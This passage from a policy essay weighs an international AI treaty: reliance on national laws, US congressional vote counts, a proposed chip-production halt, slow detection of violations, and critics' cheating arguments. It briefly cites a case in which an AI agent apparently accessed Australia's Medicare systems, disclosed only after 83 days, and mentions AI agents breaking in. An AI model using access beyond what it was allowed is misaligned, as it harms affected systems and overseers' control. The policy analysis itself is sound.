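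If an international organisation regulated AI companies directly, host governments would have to let foreign officials give orders to some of their most valuable companies. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, an adviser to President Trump rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express. Trager and colleagues argue that leaving companies to national regulators also eases host governments' fears of losing their secrets. As a compromise, the international organisation could monitor companies for states that ask, which would help those that can't hire enough experts.

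Adequate laws should be easier to achieve for AI than for chemicals or modified crops, because far fewer countries need them at first. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Good laws in these three jurisdictions could therefore cover roughly 95 per cent of it. The treaty would need more members over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped development, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

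This concentration also means that a single missing law could defeat the treaty, and the most important one, the American law, is unlikely to pass. President Trump opposes binding rules for AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them supported a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win that much support, but thinks a strong general law would be much harder to pass.

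Other governments could put pressure on the companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should open their markets only to AI that has passed safety tests and independent audits. Companies respond to such laws, but often only where they have to. Just Security describes how xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from making sexualised fake images only in countries where they were illegal. Closing a market also puts no pressure on a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use.

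A treaty could instead concentrate on the companies that make chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models for about ten years, and make chips that can only run existing models. Two of the researchers explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan would still depend on national laws in the countries that design and make the chips, but officials would have fewer companies to supervise. It would not by itself cover the training chips that data centres already have.

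The weakest claim is that other countries will notice failures in time. Illegal CFC-11 went undiscovered for about five years, even though it left a measurable trace in the air. Outsiders may be able to track the chips and electricity that a large AI data centre needs, but a stolen model or a hidden test result leaves much less evidence. In the Medicare case, Australia found out after 83 days, and only because OpenAI wrote to it.

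How much delay a treaty can allow depends on the harm. Australia could safely learn of the Medicare access in September because the agent seems to have done little damage. If a model could cause an irreversible disaster, inspections and fines afterwards would come too late. For such models, the treaty would have to rely on the licence, which an authority can refuse before training begins. The authority would then need a way to predict a new model's capabilities from the training plan and earlier models. Without reliable predictions, it must either refuse more training runs than necessary or accept the risk.

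AI may also change faster than the laws. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Negotiations on state behaviour in cyberspace support their concern. The Indian Express notes that a UN group first met in 2004 and produced 11 norms in 2015, which are still voluntary. An annex that governments can update would speed up later changes but not the negotiation of the treaty itself. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, expects a global agreement could take years and wants emergency channels in the meantime.

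### The case against AI arms control

Some critics object to the aim of an AI treaty as well as to its reliance on national laws. They argue that frontier AI offers large military and economic advantages, and that a government could keep developing it without other countries reliably finding out. On this view, a country that kept its promise would fall behind one that cheated, and an excellent implementing law would make that outcome more certain.

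Distrust of this kind has limited arms control before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet government would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests. An AI treaty might likewise cover large data centres and leave out research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, so such a treaty would become less useful each year.

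Scher and colleagues, who support strict limits, accept that their agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the United States' lead, risking leaks of secrets through inspections and creating some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think the danger of extinction outweighs all this. A reader who considers that danger remote could reasonably reject their limits and still want companies to report break-ins by their AI agents.

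Current politics favours the critics. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 include no means of verification or enforcement. Researchers from both countries are nevertheless working on how to check commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, and also examines its limits.

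The argument about cheating applies most strongly to a cap on training. It applies much less to registration, record-keeping and incident reporting, because a government that requires these learns what its own companies are doing even if its rivals require nothing. For example, the United States would lose little by making OpenAI report an intrusion within 72 hours, whether or not China required the same of its developers.
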